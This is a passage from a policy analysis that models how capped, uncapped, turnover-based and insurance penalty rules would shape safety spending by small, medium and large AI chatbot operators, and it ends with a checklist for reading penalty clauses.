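In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff argue from the history of cyber insurance that, without direct regulation, insurers are unlikely to work out which AI precautions are effective or to insist on them. Their objection is strongest against Weil's hope that insurers will act as gatekeepers, because an insurer with no loss data may refuse everyone or approve everyone. Trout's nuclear example partly answers this objection, since nuclear insurers have inspected reactors for decades despite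 very few accidents. But the United States has fewer than 100 working reactors, all built to federally approved designs, whereas anyone with a model licence can launch a companion app within days.

Another objection is that compulsory insurance reduces competition. It costs small operators a larger share of their revenue, so some will leave the market to larger companies, as happened in Texas. Whether that is a loss depends on how the small operators behave, and in Texas they had worse records than the large ones. Nobody has compared the safety of large and small chatbot operators well enough to know whether the small ones are also worse.

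These proposals only partly fit behavioural safety. Chatbot harms are smaller and more frequent than the disasters Weil and Trout have in mind, so private insurers could plausibly see enough claims to price the risk without government support. Trout's rule that only the developer pays would reverse the law in the four states that shield model providers. A provider usually has far more money than a start-up that licenses its model, so making the provider pay could solve the judgment-proof problem without any insurance. But the start-up would then have little reason to add its own filters, unless its contract required it to repay the provider.

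As a smaller first step, Idaho's legislature could require each operator to post a $500,000 bond, which would let the state collect the full capped penalty even from a company that had failed. At an assumed price of 3% a year, the bond would cost a financially sound operator $15,000 a year, but a surety might demand the full $500,000 as collateral from an operator with a record like Character.AI's. Because the bond would not raise the penalty, a large operator for which $500,000 was never a serious threat would have no added reason to change its behaviour.

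## Four penalty rules applied to three operators

Suppose three chatbot operators have annual revenue of $2 million, $200 million and $50 billion, and a legislature is choosing among four penalty rules:

- The capped rule charges $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, as in Idaho and Iowa.
- The uncapped rule charges $10,000 per violation, which is Georgia's maximum, with no limit on the total.
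- The turnover rule charges up to 3% of annual turnover, and less if the operator has fewer failures.
- The insurance rule makes operators liable for all the harm they cause and requires them to insure against it at a risk-based premium.

The largest operator is an invented company about the size of OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. Companies usually calculate such figures by extending a month's or a quarter's revenue to a full year, but OpenAI would not say how it calculates its own. A source also told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so the invented operator has the same amount.

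### Assumptions

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $2m | $200m | $50bn |
| Failures a year with no safety spending (N) | 400 | 20,000 | 2 million |
| Yearly spending that halves failures (k) | $10,000 | $1m | $10m |
| Assets a court could reach | $1m | $100m | $130bn |
| Yearly gain from non-compliance | $2,000 | $300,000 | $50m |
| Spending that minimises safety costs plus harm | $53,000 | $3.47m | $131m |

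An operator that spends s a year on safety has N/(1 + s/k) failures left. The medium operator has the same curve as the earlier running example. Tsoy points out that in 2002 Gordon and Loeb used a curve from this family for security breaches, so the shape is conventional. All the numbers are guesses except the large operator's revenue and assets.

The gain from non-compliance excludes the cost of the safety programme, which the formula below counts separately. Assets include the value of staying in business.

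The calculation also assumes that:

- One law covers all of an operator's users. Each year there is a 10% chance that the operator has to pay for all of that year's failures, and otherwise it pays nothing.
- Each failure is a conversation with a different user. It contains 20 bad messages and does $1,000 of harm on average. A court counts one violation per user.
- Under the turnover rule, an operator that spends nothing on safety owes the full 3%, and halving its failures halves the fine.
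- Under the insurance rule, the premium equals the expected claims, and the insurer notices every improvement.
- Operators care only about expected profit, and they earn enough to stay open.

Let e be the expected penalty per failure. If neither a cap nor bankruptcy limits the total, the best safety programme costs

k × (√(eN/k) − 1)

a year, and it leaves the operator better off than doing nothing by

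k × (√(eN/k) − 1)²

before subtracting the gain from non-compliance. The operator adopts the programme only if this saving is larger than that gain. If eN is less than k, even the first dollar of safety spending costs more than it saves.

Under the capped rule, for example, the small operator's 400 failures would cost it $400,000. With a 10% chance of paying, its expected penalty is $40,000 a year. Dividing that by k gives 4, whose square root is 2, so the best programme costs $10,000. It halves the failures, which cuts expected penalties by $20,000 and leaves a net saving of $10,000. That is more than the $2,000 gain the operator would give up, so it adopts the programme.

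When a cap or bankruptcy does limit the total, the operator also considers doing nothing and risking the maximum.

### Results

The "most it can owe" column assumes the operator spends nothing on safety. The marginal penalty is the expected cost of one more failure at the operator's chosen level of safety spending, assuming a 10% chance that it has to pay.

| Rule | Operator | Most it can owe for a year | Share of revenue | Marginal penalty | Spending at 1% chance | At 10% | At 50% | At 10%, counting messages |
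|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | Small | $400,000 | 20% | $100 | 0 | $10,000 | $35,000 | 0 |
| Capped | Medium | $500,000 | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capped | Large | $500,000 | 0.001% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncapped | Small | $1m (all its assets) | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | $131,000 | 0 |
| Uncapped | Medium | $100m (all its assets) | 50% | $1,000 | 0 | $3.47m | $9m | 0 |
| Uncapped | Large | $20bn | 40% | $1,000 | $35m | $131m | $306m | $622m |
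| Turnover | Small | $60,000 | 3% | $15 | 0 | 0 | $7,300 | 0 |
| Turnover | Medium | $6m | 3% | $30 | 0 | 0 | $0.73m | 0 |
| Turnover | Large | $1.5bn | 3% | $75 | 0 | $29m | $77m | $29m |
| Insurance | Small | $400,000 | 20% | $100 | 0 | $10,000 | $35,000 | $10,000 |
| Insurance | Medium | $20m | 10% | $100 | 0 | 0 | $2.16m | 0 |
| Insurance | Large | $2bn | 4% | $100 | 0 | $35m | $90m | $35m |

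The $500,000 cap is 25% of the small operator's revenue, but that operator's 400 failures are too few to reach it. For the insurance rule, the table shows the average annual harm. The insurer pays damages for that harm, and the operator pays the premium.

The uncapped rule leads the medium and large operators to spend the right amount at a 10% chance, because $10,000 happens to equal the assumed harm divided by that chance.

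### Why the small operator ignores the larger penalty

With a 10% chance of being penalised, the small operator spends $10,000 on safety when the penalty is $1,000 per violation, but nothing when it is $10,000. Under the uncapped rule, it would owe $4 million if it did nothing, but it has only $1 million to lose, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. The best safety programme would cost $53,000 and leave $63,000 in expected penalties, for a total of $116,000. The operator therefore spends nothing and risks bankruptcy.

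This result is sensitive to the guess about assets. If the same operator had $1.2 million in assets instead of $1 million, it would spend $53,000. Firms can also arrange their finances to shield assets from a court, as Che and Spier show in work cited by *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of how large an enforceable penalty can be.

The turnover rule has even less effect on the small operator. Three per cent of its revenue is $60,000, so with a 10% chance of a penalty, doing nothing has an expected cost of $6,000 a year. A 3% ceiling is lower than Idaho's cap for any operator with less than about $16.7 million in revenue.

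The insurance rule works better for the small operator than the averages suggest. The operator's $400,000 of yearly harm might be an 8% chance of a single death, valued at $5 million. Without insurance, the operator could lose at most $1 million. With a 10% chance of having to pay after a death, it would expect to lose $8,000 a year and would spend nothing on safety. An insurer that has to pay the full $5 million would charge $40,000 a year, or $20,000 if the operator spent $10,000 on precautions.

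### Why the larger operators respond so differently

The capped rule gives the large operator no reason to spend anything, since $500,000 is about five minutes of its revenue. Even if all fifty states adopted the rule and won their cases, the operator would pay $25 million, half of what it gains by not complying.

Under the turnover rule, the marginal penalty is five times as high for the large operator as for the small one, although their failures do the same harm. This is because the large operator earns $25,000 for each failure it would have without safety spending, while the small one earns $5,000.

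Growth also affects the turnover ceiling, because the AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, applies the percentage to turnover in the preceding financial year. If the large operator had doubled its sales since then, its ceiling would be $750 million instead of $1.5 billion.

In Europe, the medium operator's ceiling would be €15 million, or 3% of its turnover if it counted as a small mid-cap company, since these get the lower of the two figures. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines small mid-caps as companies with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. With 300 staff and a $100 million balance sheet, the medium operator would qualify whatever its turnover. At a 10% chance of a fine, it would spend nothing on safety under either ceiling. At 50%, it would spend more than twice as much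 under the higher ceiling as under the lower one.

The insurance rule also does not change the medium operator's behaviour at a 10% chance. The operator's best programme would leave it $172,000 better off, less than the $300,000 it gains from non-compliance. The large operator responds, but it spends $35 million instead of $131 million and leaves 447,000 failures instead of 141,000. Damages cover only the harm claimants prove, so they do not make up for the cases nobody brings. The large operator also gets little from the insurance itself, since it could pay $2 billion from its own assets.

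*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers can do much less to reduce harm from small risks and product accidents than from catastrophes, partly because market forces already encourage companies to make safe products. It therefore recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks rather than routine ones. Most chatbot harm falls on the operator's own users, so it counts as routine on this view. But market forces only discourage harm that customers find out about, and much chatbot harm stays private.

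### Which results survive other assumptions

In every test below, the medium and large operators spend nothing under the capped rule, and the large operator does spend under the uncapped rule. The best rule for the small and medium operators depends on the assumptions.

Enforcement affects spending the most. At a 1% chance of paying the penalty, operators spend nothing in 11 of the 12 combinations of rule and operator. Only the large operator under the uncapped rule spends anything. At a 50% chance, operators spend something in 10 of the 12. But the expected penalty under the uncapped rule is then $5,000 for a failure that does $1,000 of harm, so all three operators spend more than twice the ideal amount. A legislature that sets a high penalty to compensate for weak enforcement should lower it if enforcement improves.

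The chance of paying could also differ between rules. If private claimants succeeded in half of cases and the attorney general in one in ten, the fair comparison would be between the insurance rule at 50% and the uncapped rule at 10%. The small operator would then spend more on safety under the insurance rule than under the uncapped rule ($35,000 against nothing), while the medium operator would spend less ($2.16 million against $3.47 million).

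Counting messages instead of users multiplies each per-violation penalty by 20. Under the capped rule, the small operator would reach the cap after 25 failures. Keeping failures below that number would cost at least $150,000, so it spends nothing. Under the uncapped rule, the medium operator would in theory owe $4 billion, but 500 failures would bankrupt it, so it also spends nothing, even at a 50% chance. The large operator can still pay, so it spends $622 million, but the extra $491 million prevents only $110 million of harm.

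If cases settled at about one violation per person, as White Castle's did, the results would match those from counting violations by user. The unit of counting makes no difference under the turnover and insurance rules, because neither multiplies an amount by the number of violations.

The gain from non-compliance is the easiest assumption to get badly wrong. The examples here use gains of 0.15% of revenue or less, but an operator with many under-age subscribers could gain far more. If the gain were ten times as large for all three operators, only the large operator under the uncapped rule would spend anything at a 10% chance.

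The effects of the turnover and insurance rules also depend on how officials and insurers apply them. If the regulator charged $1,000 per failure up to the ceiling, instead of reducing the fine in proportion to failures, the medium operator would spend nothing even at a 50% chance. If insurers passed on only half of the reduction in expected claims, no operator would spend anything under the insurance rule at a 10% chance, although the small and large operators would only narrowly decide against it.

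### A checklist for reading a penalty clause

1. What counts as one violation? If the clause does not define it, calculate the total by message and by user. Regulations may settle the question later. In Iowa, for example, the Iowa General Assembly told the attorney general to adopt rules for administering its chatbot law.

2. How much does each violation cost, and is that a minimum, a fixed sum or a maximum? The amount may be in another statute. Connecticut and Hawaii treat breaches of their companion chatbot laws as unfair or deceptive practices, according to Orrick.

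3. Is there a total cap, and does it renew every year, with every case or never? Divide the cap by the amount per violation to find the point after which further violations are free. Caps are a choice. The Nebraska Legislature set a $1,000 penalty for misusing farmers' data in the same bill as its chatbot law, but capped only the chatbot penalties.

4. Who can sue, and who pays for the case? Nebraska's attorney general can recover legal fees and investigation costs on top of the capped penalty, which makes a case against a rich operator easier to justify.

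5. How likely is the operator to be caught and made to pay? Multiply the largest possible payment by that probability. If the result is less than a safety measure costs, the penalty alone won't persuade the operator to buy it. Try 1% as well as 10%, since nobody knows the true figure.

6. Can the operator pay? Compare the largest payment with the assets a court could reach and any insurance that covers it. Beyond that point, a higher penalty adds nothing.

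7. Does the penalty rise with the harm? Work out what the operator would owe for one more failure, and then for a much worse one. California's law on customer service chatbots raises the maximum from $5,000 for a first violation to $10,000 for later ones, so it responds to repetition but not to severity. The state's law on shared pricing algorithms comes closer, with criminal penalties of up to $6 million or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater.
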